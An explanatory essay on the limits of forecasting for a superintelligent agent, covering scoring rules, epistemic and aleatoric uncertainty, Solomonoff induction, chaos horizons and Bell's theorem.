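# Better inference and certain prediction: what greater intelligence can and cannot know about the future

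## What it means to infer better and to predict with certainty

Forecasting an event means estimating beforehand how probable each outcome is. People differ widely in how well they do this, partly because some reason better than others. Two analysts can study the same weather charts or company accounts, and one will infer more from them. An agent far more intelligent than any human should therefore forecast better than any human. Concluding that such an agent would know for certain what will happen requires a separate argument, though people discussing superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence well beyond human ability, sometimes assume it would.

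Inference is working out from available information how probable each outcome is. Certain prediction is assigning probability 1 to an outcome, correctly and for good reason. An agent could infer flawlessly and still rarely be able to predict with certainty. An advanced agent is a system that reasons and acts far better than any human but still obeys the laws of physics. How often it could predict with certainty depends on where people's present uncertainty comes from. Some comes from poor reasoning, some from measurements nobody has made, and some, perhaps, from randomness in the world itself.

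### The best forecast from given information

Take an event that either happens or does not, and let p be the probability that it happens given everything the forecaster has to go on. The forecaster announces a number q. A common penalty is the squared difference between q and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. With probability p the penalty is (1 − q)², and with probability 1 − p it is q², so on average it comes to

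p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. The best forecast is therefore the probability of the outcome given the information. The other term, p(1 − p), is the same whatever the forecaster announces. If p is 0.7, the average penalty cannot fall below 0.21, however long the forecaster thinks. Someone who always announces 100% gets a penalty of 0 on the 70% of days when the event happens and 1 on the other 30%, for an average of 0.30.

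A scoring rule is "strictly proper" if forecasters minimise their average penalty only by announcing the true probabilities. Holzmann and Eulert (2014) proved in *The role of the information set for forecasting* that, under any such rule, no forecast made from the same information does better on average than the conditional probability, and only an identical forecast does as well. They also proved that extra information never makes this ideal forecast worse on average. The forecast stays the same if the extra information is irrelevant to the outcome given what the forecaster already had.

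An agent can predict an outcome with certainty only if the leftover p(1 − p) is zero. This requires p to be 0 or 1, which means the agent's information already settles the outcome. Otherwise, an agent that claims certainty is making a mistake, even if its prediction turns out to be right.

All of this concerns the right p, which a forecaster may not have. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that a forecast can be optimal given the agent's beliefs even when those beliefs match reality badly. Nobody can look up the right p, either. Dawid (2014) surveyed, in *On Individual Risk*, what it could mean for a single event to have a probability. The approach he found most promising yields essentially unique values, but only relative to a stated body of information, and typically nobody can compute them. So p marks a ceiling, the best accuracy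 any agent could reach on a given kind of question with given information. The distance between present human performance and this ceiling is the headroom, which is hard to estimate because the ceiling is seldom known.

### Scoring a forecaster

The Brier score is the squared penalty averaged over many questions. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. How much money a given improvement is worth depends on the decision at stake.

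Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by announcing something other than what they believed. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wrote that a forecaster who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". He gave an example with ten forecasts, in which rain fell three times. Announcing 30% every time would have scored 0.21, while the actual forecasts, which varied with the day, scored about 0.095 (lower is better). Brier's own figures are twice these because he added the penalties for "rain" and "no rain" together.

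A forecaster is calibrated if events given probability p happen a fraction p of the time. Brier's forecasters fell short of this. In a run of 85 forecasts, it rained after only about half of those that gave rain a probability of 80% or more. Calibration is desirable, but *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) notes that it is not difficult to achieve if the forecasts don't have to be informative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but gives listeners no information that distinguishes today from any other day.

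In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to separate the cheap virtue from the expensive one. He split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error.

The uncertainty term is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) notes that this term equals the score of someone who always announces the base rate, so it serves as a benchmark. Resolution and calibration error are both calculated by grouping the occasions by the number the forecaster announced. Resolution is the average squared distance between the event's frequency in each group and the base rate, and it is large when the forecaster can tell one occasion from another. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's announced number and the event's frequency in that group.

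Someone with a record of past forecasts can always repair poor calibration, for example by relabelling "80%" as "50%" if those forecasts came true half the time. Zhu and Ebert, in a guide to verifying weather forecasts, stress that no such correction improves resolution. A correction can even destroy it. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, re-examined a method for recalibrating image classifiers, programs that assign probabilities to what a picture shows. On a test with a hundred categories, the method cut average calibration error from 0.039 to 0.003 (in hundredths of a Brier point), but the Brier score worsened from 0.327 to 0.865 and the share of pictures classified correctly fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. Good calibration alone is weak evidence that a forecaster, human or machine, is near the ceiling.

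### A coin from a bag

Someone draws a coin from a bag of identical-looking coins. Half of them land heads 90% of the time, and the other half 10% of the time. The drawn coin comes with a record of its past tosses. How probable is heads on the next toss?

Someone who knows only what the bag holds, or who has the record but can't interpret it, gives heads a probability of 50% and expects a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who can interpret the record does better. The two kinds of coin are equally likely at first. Each recorded head multiplies the odds of a heads-heavy coin by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. After a single head the odds are nine to one, so the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and the expected score is about 0.15. Three recorded tosses bring the expected score to about 0.11, and a long record brings it to 0.09. Neither more tosses nor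 greater intelligence can lower it further, because even a reader who is sure which coin it is gives heads a probability of 90% or 10%, for an expected score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09.

A lower score requires facts about this particular toss, such as the speed and spin of the coin as it leaves the hand. Someone who films the launch and can call the result correctly 99 times in 100 scores about 0.01.

| Forecaster | Announces | Resolution | Calibration error | Expected Brier score |
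|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows only the bag | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Knows which coin it is | 90% or 10% | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Knows which coin, claims certainty | 100% or 0% | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Measures the toss | 99% or 1% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.01 |

For anyone who had the record all along, the fall from 0.25 to 0.09 came from better inference. The fall from 0.09 towards 0 required new information that even a better reader could not get from the record. Reasoning was still necessary, because predicting where a spinning coin will land takes both pictures of it and the ability to calculate from them. A forecaster who rounds 90% up to 100% gains no knowledge and scores worse on average.

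### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Statisticians divide the coin-watcher's uncertainty into two parts, epistemic and aleatoric. Epistemic uncertainty (from the Greek for knowledge) is the part that more knowledge or better reasoning would remove, such as doubt about which coin came out of the bag. Aleatoric uncertainty (from the Latin for dice) is the part that remains after a forecaster has used all of a stated body of information.

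Whether an uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the stated body of information. Uncertainty about the next toss is aleatoric for the reader of the record but mostly epistemic for the person with the camera. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) also uses a coin toss to make this point, and concludes that the distinction is unambiguous only within a particular model of analysis. The engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen had reached a similar position in *Aleatory or epistemic?* (2009), where they call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it and aleatory if not. On this account, "aleatoric" describes what a modeller can do about an uncertainty, so the label does not show that the outcome is undetermined in nature.

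More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, so the popular definition of it as whatever shrinks with more data cannot be right as it stands. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) shows this with a small example. A forecaster must predict a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. They can collect as many observations as they like, but all of them come from a source whose results are fair coin flips unrelated to the bit. After a million observations, the forecaster is still at 50%. A single observation from a different source would reveal the bit, so the uncertainty is a lack of knowledge, even though no amount of the usual data reduces it.

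Young also considered a noisier version in which a small share of the usual data comes from the informative place. If that share is one in a thousand, the forecaster needs on the order of a thousand observations before they help at all. So when someone reports that more data has stopped improving a forecast, the cause may be the kind of data collected, and the report may be little evidence about whether the event can be predicted.

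The coin example leaves out another kind of ignorance because it describes the bag in advance. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls this ontological uncertainty, doubt about whether the forecaster's variables and categories are adequate. If the bag also held two-headed coins that nobody had mentioned, a forecaster could reason flawlessly about the two kinds they knew of and still be wrong about p.

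### Three senses of "irreducible"

Arguments about the limits of prediction often turn on the claim that some uncertainty is irreducible. The word has at least three meanings here.

An uncertainty can be irreducible given the information available, as the coin reader's 0.09 is. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (Catt, 2026) works out this kind of limit using a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared one. The expected loss of any method splits into a part fixed by the information and a part due to the method's distance from the true probabilities. A better method can shrink only the second part. The first part also depends on how far ahead the forecast reaches, and it doesn't always grow with a longer horizon. In one of Catt's examples, a monthly series with a strong yearly cycle, the current value alone is almost useless for forecasting six months ahead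 but highly informative about the same month next year.

Svetunkov (2026), in *Five assumptions behind "forecastability"*, distrusts labelling things forecastable or not. A sales series may look impossible to forecast only because the analyst does not know when the promotions ran, so Svetunkov would rather ask why it is hard to forecast. This is a fair objection to the label alone, but a much weaker one to a limit on forecast accuracy that is stated for specific information, a specific horizon and a specific scoring rule.

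An uncertainty can also be irreducible for an observer with limited computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short secret seed into a long string of bits by fixed rules. Suppose the seed has 128 bits and an observer who knows the program has seen a few hundred bits of output. Almost certainly only one seed fits that output, so the observer's information determines the next bit, and p is 0 or 1. But finding the seed by trial and error means searching about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities, and if the generator is strong, no observer with a feasible amount of computing power can predict the next bit noticeably better than a coin flip. Such generators are only conjectured to exist, though modern cryptography relies on that conjecture. With the same information, an observer with unlimited computing power would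 score 0 here and a realistic one about 0.25.

The earlier result was that no amount of thought can beat the best forecast from the given information. The generator shows that even a great deal of thought may fall short of that forecast, and greater intelligence could help narrow the gap.

Finally, an uncertainty is irreducible for any physical agent if no agent that obeys the laws of physics could remove it before the event, whatever that agent measured or computed. This is the sense that matters for certain prediction by an advanced agent, and from here on "irreducible uncertainty" has only this meaning. Irreducibility in this sense is much harder to establish than in the others. An agent with better data or better algorithms might still forecast an election that nobody can forecast from published polls or with present computers.

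### Thinking, measuring and acting

An agent that wants to be less uncertain about an outcome can do three things about it.

A more intelligent system can improve its forecasts, sometimes greatly, by thinking harder about the information it already has. Finzi and colleagues cite AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play at board games from the rules alone, without learning from human games. The rules already implied everything it learned about good play, and it worked this out through computation. But thinking cannot make a forecast better than the available information allows, and limited computing may keep the forecast well below that limit.

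A more intelligent system can raise the limit on how well it can predict by measuring more, whether by filming a coin toss or asking a question. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* describes a chatbot that cannot tell what its user wants. If the chatbot must answer at once, the uncertainty is irreducible for it, but if it may ask a follow-up question, the uncertainty is reducible. Access, the precision of instruments and, ultimately, physics limit what can be measured.

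It can also act on the world to make one outcome more likely. Someone who places the coin heads up can predict "heads" with near certainty without knowing anything about the dynamics of tossing. Acting changes p, while thinking and measuring only help to find it. But an agent can only do this for outcomes it has the power to influence, and many are beyond its reach.

Five views about advanced agents and the future differ over which of these limits bind, and how soon.

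- Uncertainty is ignorance, and a good enough reasoner with good enough data can remove it. Its classic figure is the all-knowing intelligence that Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined.
- Chaos, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, and quantum physics together set a ceiling that no reasoner can pass.
- Some futures admit no shortcut, so that even an agent with the rules and the full present state could learn the result only by letting the process run.
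- A predictor inside the world limits itself, because it is part of what it has to predict and because its forecasts change what people do.
- Agents need to steer more than they need to predict, so an agent that can keep correcting its course may get what it wants with quite modest foresight.

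## The view that uncertainty is ignorance a better reasoner can remove

On this view, the present fixes the future, and people are unsure of the future only because they lack facts or reason badly. The French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace gave the idea its classic form in 1814. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), he imagined an intelligence that knows all the forces of nature and the position of everything at a single instant, and can use all of this in its calculations. Nothing would be uncertain for it, and "the future, as the past, would be present to its eyes".

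The intelligence Laplace imagined must know the exact laws of nature and the exact state of the universe at one moment, and have unlimited power to calculate. The laws must also allow only one future for each present, which Laplace based on the principle that nothing happens without a cause. If all these conditions hold, the conclusion that the intelligence could predict the future with certainty is close to a tautology, since every probability is then 0 or 1. The dispute is about how close a real agent could come to having this knowledge and calculating power.

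Laplace's evidence came from astronomy. People had once feared comets as signs of divine anger. Edmond Halley recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as one body and predicted its return in late 1758 or early 1759. Alexis Clairaut calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path and put its closest approach to the sun near the start of April 1759. Laplace reported that observations confirmed this. He inferred that the path of a single molecule of air is as certain as a planet's orbit, and that "the only difference between them is that which comes from our ignorance". This is a large extrapolation, because Clairaut dealt with one force and a few large bodies, whereas a molecule of air collides with others billions of times a second.

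Laplace thought the human mind approaches such an intelligence but will always remain "infinitely removed" from it. Most of his book teaches probability to reasoners who lack it. In one example, one of three urns holds only black balls and the other two hold only white. Someone who knows only this gives a probability of one third that a ball drawn from the third urn will be black. Although the urns don't change, that person should raise the probability to one half on learning that the first urn holds white balls, and can be certain on learning that the second does too.

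### Probability as a description of knowledge

The American physicist E. T. Jaynes built a general account of probability on this idea. A frequency, such as how often a coin has landed heads, is a measurable fact about the world, but Jaynes (1989) argued in *Clearing Up Mysteries* that a probability represents what somebody knows. He used the term "mind projection fallacy" for treating something in one's own head as a property of nature. In *Probability Theory as Logic*, Jaynes (1990) described one form of the fallacy as a step from "My own ignorance" to "Nature is indeterminate". People take that step when they call a process random and mean that randomness is a property of the process, like its mass.

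In *Physics of "Random Experiments"*, Jaynes (1994) described testing the idea at home with a pickle jar lid, a lopsided "coin" whose inside counted as heads. He tossed it about six feet up and let it fall on a linoleum floor. A twist chosen to favour heads gave 99 heads in 100 tosses, and the same technique aimed at tails gave no heads in 50. Spinning the lid on its edge gave no heads in 100, and tumbling it end over end gave 54 in 100. The lid therefore has no single probability of heads, because the result depends on how it is tossed.

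Jaynes answered the objection that the probability belongs to the lid together with a way of tossing it. Once physicists understand how a set-up works, the probability of each outcome becomes the probability of the starting conditions that lead to it. Each time they learn what produces the earlier conditions, "physical probability" moves back another step. This process can remove it entirely only if the deepest laws are deterministic, and on the usual reading of quantum theory they are not. Jaynes disagreed with that reading, and predicted that within a century every schoolchild would know the true causes of microscopic events.

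Jaynes also argued that no experiment could show that an event has no cause, because an experimenter can report at most that they haven't found one. This is a good reason not to infer indeterminism from ignorance, but it isn't evidence that a cause exists.

Jaynes conceded that one could write a hundred completely deterministic computer programs whose output looks like random events occurring at a steady average rate. An experimenter who did not know the rule would have almost no chance of discovering it just by collecting more data. Uncertainty can therefore come entirely from ignorance even when a reasoner cannot remove it, as with the pseudorandom generators described earlier.

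### How much the evidence already contains

Jaynes was mainly concerned with what uncertainty is, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, addressed how large it is, claiming that people extract only a tiny part of the information in their evidence. His story *That Alien Message*, published on 22 May 2008, takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. Stars begin to brighten and dim, one each second, and over a month and a half they transmit a grid of about four million bits. Physicists have ten years to study it before the next grid arrives. They work out that it shows objects in a five-dimensional space, and after two more grids they have most of the laws of the objects' motion. Later grids hold few surprises. The humans in the story stand for an AI, and the slow-witted senders stand for the people who built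 it.

Yudkowsky concluded that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, among its hypotheses by the third frame, though perhaps not as the favourite. He accepted that evidence has limits. A reasoner cannot expect one bit to rule out more than half of the remaining probability, and a signal uncorrelated with some quantity carries no information about it. But he argued that these limits lie far above anything people achieve. Forty perfectly informative bits, each halving the possibilities, are enough to pick one hypothesis out of a trillion.

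The story illustrates the claim but can't confirm it. It is also about learning laws, which is the most favourable case because the known laws of physics are short, so a reasoner may need few bits to find them. Forecasting a particular event usually also requires knowing the state of particular things, which can take an enormous number of bits. Three frames of a falling apple might suggest a theory of gravity, but they contain almost no information about when the next apple will drop, because that depends on its stalk, which the frames don't show.

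### Solomonoff induction

Yudkowsky's standard for perfect use of evidence was Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that it essentially solves the problem of how to reason from data. No computer can carry it out exactly, so it serves as an ideal. Given observations as a string of 0s and 1s, the method assigns a probability to the next symbol.

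1. List every program that a general-purpose computer could run, and treat each as a hypothesis about what is producing the data.
2. Give a program of n bits the weight 2⁻ⁿ. This is the chance of writing exactly that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, and every extra bit halves it.
3. As data arrive, drop each program whose output conflicts with them.
4. Add up the weight of the surviving programs that print 1 next, and compare it with the weight of those that print 0. The shares are the forecast.

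Suppose the program "alternate 1 and 0 for ever" takes 10 bits, and "alternate for a hundred symbols, then print only 0s" takes 20. Both fit a hundred alternating symbols, but the shorter one has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the weight, so between these two the method favours continued alternation by that ratio. If a 0 comes next instead, the shorter program is ruled out.

In a second version, the hypotheses assign probabilities to the symbols instead of printing them, and step 3 multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to what happened. Rathmanner and Hutter explain that the two versions agree up to a constant factor. The second version shows more clearly that the list includes chance processes, such as a fair coin, as long as a program can compute their probabilities.

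Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the method's total error is finite. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for the true process. The method's probability for any string is a weighted sum over all the hypotheses, and one term in the sum is the true process's own probability times 2⁻ᴷ. The method therefore never gives a string less than 2⁻ᴷ times its true probability. Measured in logarithms, it falls behind the truth by at most K bits, however long the string. This shortfall is the sum of the shortfalls at each step, and a standard inequality ties the squared gap between forecast and true probability at each step to the average shortfall there. Adding over all steps and both symbols gives

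expected total of (forecast probability − true probability)² < K ln 2 + a constant.

If K is 100, the total is at most about 69, ignoring the constant, or about 35 if we count only one of the two symbols, as in the Brier scores above. A forecaster who was always off by 0.1 would reach the limit of 35 after about 3,500 predictions. Since the bound holds for any number of predictions, the errors must shrink toward zero.

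The squared gap is the (q − p)² term in the earlier formula, and the theorem does not affect the other term, p(1 − p). It guarantees that the predictions converge to the true probabilities, which match the outcomes only when the true process is deterministic. For a fair coin, the ideal reasoner's prediction settles at one half and its score stays at about 0.25, however many tosses it sees. Programs that store every toss so far are about as long as the record, and those that predict heads next have about the same total weight as those that predict tails.

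With a deterministic sequence, such as every 74th binary digit of π, the forecasts of Solomonoff's ideal reasoner approach certainty but never reach it. Rathmanner and Hutter give a lower limit on the doubt that remains after n symbols, roughly 2 to the power of minus the length of the shortest program for the number n. After a million 1s in a row, the method still gives 0 a tiny probability of coming next. That probability is slightly higher than it was after 982,093 1s, because a program that switches to 0 after a round number of 1s is shorter.

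*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states the theorem in a strong form, for every process with computable probabilities. It does not extend to every biased coin, because some biases are numbers that no program can compute. The size of K is a larger problem for forecasting, because in a deterministic world K has to cover the starting state as well as the laws. A litre of air holds more than 10²² molecules. If describing them took even one bit each, the bound would allow too much error to be useful.

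Real predictors also only approximate the ideal. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) worked out how much error this adds when a predictor falls short of the ideal by a total of η bits, averaged over all processes with the simple ones weighted most. The extra squared error, averaged the same way, is only of order η. In a single process of complexity K, however, it can be of order η × 2ᴷ. If η is 0.01 and K is 20, that is around 10,000, compared with roughly 14 for the ideal method.

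To prove that errors this large can occur, Li and Teng took a history to which the ideal method assigns a very low probability and replaced the forecasts that follow it with fifty-fifty guesses. Because the history is so unlikely, this hardly affects the average error, but in the world where it does occur, every one of those guesses is poor. A reasoner that is almost ideal on average may therefore be far from ideal in the world it is actually in. Li and Teng suggest that this helps explain why large language models can do well on benchmarks overall and badly in rare settings.

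### Most uncertainty, or all of it

A moderate version of this view is that better reasoning and more measurement would remove most of the uncertainty people face in practice. An extreme version is that they would remove all of it for an agent that actually exists in the world.

Jaynes's writings give good examples of the moderate claim. Doctors test a new drug on many patients because they cannot trace its chemical reactions in each one. If they could, Jaynes wrote, they could predict exactly what it would do for each individual. That was impossible in 1994, but much of the doubt about a given patient is ignorance that a better-equipped agent might reduce. An agent can often predict well without knowing the details. Jaynes used what is known about the concentration of sugar in water to calculate how the sugar spreads. The calculation reveals little about the velocity of any one molecule,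 but with some 10¹⁶ molecules the forecast of their combined flow is highly reliable.

Yudkowsky's position is moderate too. He was inclined to bet that even a superintelligence would never come close to using its evidence with full efficiency, though he did not trust himself to set limits on one. Laplace made the extreme claim only about an imaginary being. Jaynes (1996) came nearer to it in *Probability in Quantum Theory*, which explored a unified view in which probability plays the same role in quantum theory as in the analysis of measurement errors.

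The extreme version, applied to real agents, seems to be mostly an unstated assumption. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) write that people often assume a superintelligence's power is practically unbounded, partly because of Laplace's picture. They reject that picture, arguing that approximate knowledge of the present does not always give even approximate knowledge of the future.

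How much "most" amounts to is an empirical question, and the answer varies with the kind of question being asked. Solomonoff's theorem cannot answer it, because the theorem holds equally well whether the world is deterministic or random.

### Whether a mind inside the world could remove it

*Mind projection fallacy*, a reference page on Jaynes's idea, sums up the view in a slogan: "Uncertainty is in the mind, not in reality." This is true of a coin that has landed under someone's hand. The coin is already heads or tails, and only the people looking at the hand are uncertain. That doesn't mean they can remove their uncertainty, which depends on whether they can lift the hand.

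Some facts are already settled but cannot yet be known for certain. Suppose a star ten light-years away flared yesterday. Light from the flare won't reach Earth for almost ten years. An agent here could try to predict the flare from older light, but it could not yet see anything that reached the star from its far side after that light left. Even if every event has a cause, nobody on Earth can yet know all the causes of the flare.

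Jaynes made a similar distinction. Physicists who describe a gas by probabilities are ignorant of the exact positions of its molecules, and he called this ignorance "avoidable in principle but unavoidable in practice". The practical obstacle to predicting a coin toss is precision. If the coin turns over fifty times on the way down, a one per cent change in its initial spin swaps heads and tails. A machine that controls the toss precisely enough can overcome this obstacle.

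Jaynes also accepted a limit that better machinery might not overcome. He agreed with the physicist Niels Bohr that measuring a system disturbs it, and that the disturbance restricts what an experimenter can learn and therefore what anyone can predict. He disputed only whether the restriction is as large as Bohr supposed, and thought that laboratory work might soon settle the question. So a person can accept Jaynes's whole account of probability, believe that every event has a cause, and still expect some uncertainty that no agent can remove if it has to learn about the world by measuring it.

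## The view that chaos and quantum physics set a ceiling

Any agent that learns about the world by measuring it will have some error in its knowledge of the present, and in a chaotic system that error grows exponentially. Heninger and Johnson based their case against Laplace's picture on this. They imagined an agent with unlimited thinking power and memory that still obeys the laws of physics, so that anything it cannot do is also beyond every lesser agent. Even this agent cannot reduce its error to zero, so after some time it cannot predict in detail what a chaotic system will do. Any task that depends on such a prediction therefore has a low ceiling on performance.

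People can be close to the ceiling on a task because the task is easy or because it is impossibly hard. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) illustrates this with games. Almost every child learns to force a draw at tic-tac-toe, so a superintelligence could do no better. At chess, humans were far from the ceiling, and computers have beaten the best players since 1997. At pinball, nobody can plan a shot if the ball will bounce more than a few times before it returns.

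The argument depends on both chaos and quantum physics. Chaos amplifies errors but does not create them, so it would not limit Laplace's imaginary intelligence, which starts with no errors. Quantum physics introduces an error that no agent can remove, but in a parked car or a falling brick that error is far too small to matter. Irreducible uncertainty about large objects arises where a chaotic process, or a device such as a Geiger counter, magnifies quantum uncertainty.

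### The horizon formula

Suppose a forecaster's estimate of the starting state is off by a small amount δ₀. In a chaotic system the error grows at a rate proportional to its current size, so after a time t it is about δ₀ × e^(λt), where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. If the forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ, the forecast is useful until the error reaches Δ. Solving for that time gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

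Each tenfold improvement in measurement adds only 2.3/λ to T. To double T, the forecaster has to square the ratio Δ/δ₀, for example by measuring the starting state to one part in a trillion instead of one part in a million. Heninger and Johnson call these logarithmic returns. Accepting a forecast that is ten times coarser also adds 2.3/λ to T. When Δ is as large as the system's whole range of motion, T is roughly the prediction horizon, beyond which a forecast is no better than the long-run average.

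*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) tests this on a simple rule: square the current number and subtract 1.9. The number stands for an object's position in metres, and each step takes a second. If the object starts at 0.5, an error of one ångström (10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom) ruins the forecast after about 44 seconds. In a second test, with a slightly different standard for when a forecast has failed, measuring a million times more precisely extended the horizon from 49 seconds to 74. The formula fits this result if λ is about 0.55 per second, which means the error grows by about 70% at each step. Measuring down to the Planck length, around 10⁻³⁵ metres, which the paper treats as the smallest measurable distance, made the horizon only about three times as long. In a simulation of three bodies attracting one another by gravity, the same improvement extended it from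 1,865 seconds to 10,394.

More computing power helps with only part of this. A computer's rounding errors grow like any others, but it can keep them small by carrying more digits, and the number of digits needed rises only in proportion to T. The computer cannot supply digits of the starting state that nobody has measured. Errors also enter along the way. The sources Heninger and Johnson mention are theories untested in the conditions at hand, outside forces the forecaster left out, and thermal noise.

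The formula assumes that λ is the same for errors of every size. In a turbulent fluid such as the atmosphere, the main practical case, the smallest eddies change fastest, so tiny errors grow faster than large ones. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz pointed out in 1969 that each improvement in measurement may then extend the forecast by less than the one before, and the horizon may approach a finite limit however small the starting error.

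### Pinball

Heninger (2023) worked through an example in which the errors are easy to follow. Three round disks stand at the corners of a triangle on a flat, frictionless table. Each has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between neighbouring disks is 5 cm. A ball, which Heninger treats as a point, travels in straight lines at constant speed and bounces perfectly. A player wants to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

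Compare two launches that are parallel but a tiny distance d apart.

1. Both balls hit the first disk, at slightly different places on its curved edge. The edge faces a slightly different way at each place, and the two directions differ by an angle of at least d/R.
2. A ball that meets a surface tilted by some extra angle leaves at twice that angle, so the two paths now diverge by at least 2d/R.
3. Each ball travels at least a distance L to the next disk. By then the paths are at least 2Ld/R apart, which is 5d.

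Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. After twelve bounces, the error has grown by a factor of at least 5¹², or about 244 million, so an error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres becomes at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits a disk in the middle, the other misses it. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about four bounces, because ln 1000 / ln 5 is 4.3.

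| Error in the starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2.4 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres | 3 |
| 1 micrometre | 6 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ metres (an atom) | 12 |
| 10⁻¹³ metres | 16 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ metres | 22 |

Heninger concludes that no intelligence could ever predict more than 12 bounces because, he argues, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes it impossible to place the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. Under this principle, the more exactly an object's position is fixed, the less exact its momentum must be. But this trade-off limits heavy objects much less than he suggests. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the best compromise between position and sideways speed leaves an effective error of around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, which allows about 22 bounces. Gravitational-wave detectors already measure mirror movements smaller than that error.

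So the limit of 12 bounces is not a law of nature, though in practice the roughness of the disks and the motion of their atoms would probably stop an agent's predictions well before 22. The mistake does little to weaken the argument, because the corrected limit allows ten million times more precision but less than doubles the number of bounces.

### The solar system

Laplace took his best evidence from astronomy, but the planets' orbits are chaotic too, although the chaos develops very slowly. The French astronomer Jacques Laskar calculated in 1989 that errors in the positions of the inner planets grow about tenfold every ten million years. If astronomers misplace the Earth by 15 metres today, their forecast will be off by about 150 metres in ten million years. In a hundred million years it will be off by 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the sun, so astronomers cannot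 predict which side of the sun the Earth will be on. Measuring the Earth's position a million times more precisely would extend the forecast by sixty million years.

In 2009 Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau ran 2,501 simulations of the next five billion years. Mercury's starting orbit differed by less than a millimetre from one simulation to the next. In about 1% of the simulations, Mercury's orbit became so elongated that it could hit Venus or the sun. Astronomers cannot tell which of these futures is the real one, so they can only give such an orbit a probability of about 1%.

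Still, astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead with great accuracy. Knowing that a system is chaotic is little help in judging whether an agent can predict it for long enough, which depends on how the system's Lyapunov time, 1/λ, compares with the period the agent cares about. AI Impacts gives the example of earthquakes. The churning of the Earth's mantle may be chaotic, but its Lyapunov time is unlikely to be less than 100,000 years, so this chaos would not stop anyone from predicting an earthquake next year. Earthquakes are hard to predict for other reasons, including the difficulty of measuring what happens inside a fault, which a better-equipped agent might overcome.

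### What Bell's theorem rules out

Physicists have long asked whether particles have hidden properties, missing from quantum theory, that determine how they will behave. If they do, an agent that learned those properties could predict outcomes for which quantum theory gives only probabilities.

A source can send out pairs of photons in opposite directions, each towards a polarising filter. Quantum theory gives each photon a 50% chance of passing its filter, yet when the two filters are at the same angle, both photons pass or neither does. Matching instructions carried from the source could explain this agreement, but the physicist John Bell proved in 1964 that no such instructions can reproduce all of quantum theory's predictions, provided that neither photon's behaviour depends on the distant filter's setting and that the settings are independent of the instructions.

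A short version of the proof uses four angles. The experimenter sets the left filter to 0° or 45° and the right filter to 22.5° or 67.5°. If instructions determine everything, each pair of photons has a definite result, pass or fail, for all four angles. If the results match between 0° and 22.5°, between 22.5° and 45°, and between 45° and 67.5°, then the results for 0° and 67.5° must also match. So every pair has either a mismatch between neighbouring angles or a match between 0° and 67.5°. The probabilities of these four possibilities (three mismatches and one match) must therefore add up to at least 1. Quantum theory gives each a probability of 14.6%, for a total of 0.59. Experiments agree with quantum theory, and since 2015 they have done so with the main loopholes closed.

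Bell's theorem excludes instructions of this kind, but it allows hidden facts that would improve a forecast a little, say from 50% to 60%. In 2011, Roger Colbeck and Renato Renner ruled out such facts, under assumptions close to Bell's, in *No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power*.

The core of their proof extends the same chain from two angles for each filter to 100. Neighbouring answers then almost always match, and the total falls from 0.59 to about 0.012. An agent with extra information of any kind assigns some probability p to the left photon passing at the first angle. The probability of passing can change from one angle to the next by no more than the chance of a mismatch. The last angle is almost at right angles to the first, so passing at the last almost always goes with failing at the first. Adding these limits around the whole chain shows that p and 1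 − p differ by at most 0.012 on average. So p is within about 0.006 of one half, and the extra information barely improves the prediction. More angles shrink the advantage towards zero. Colbeck and Renner then extended the result to other quantum measurements.

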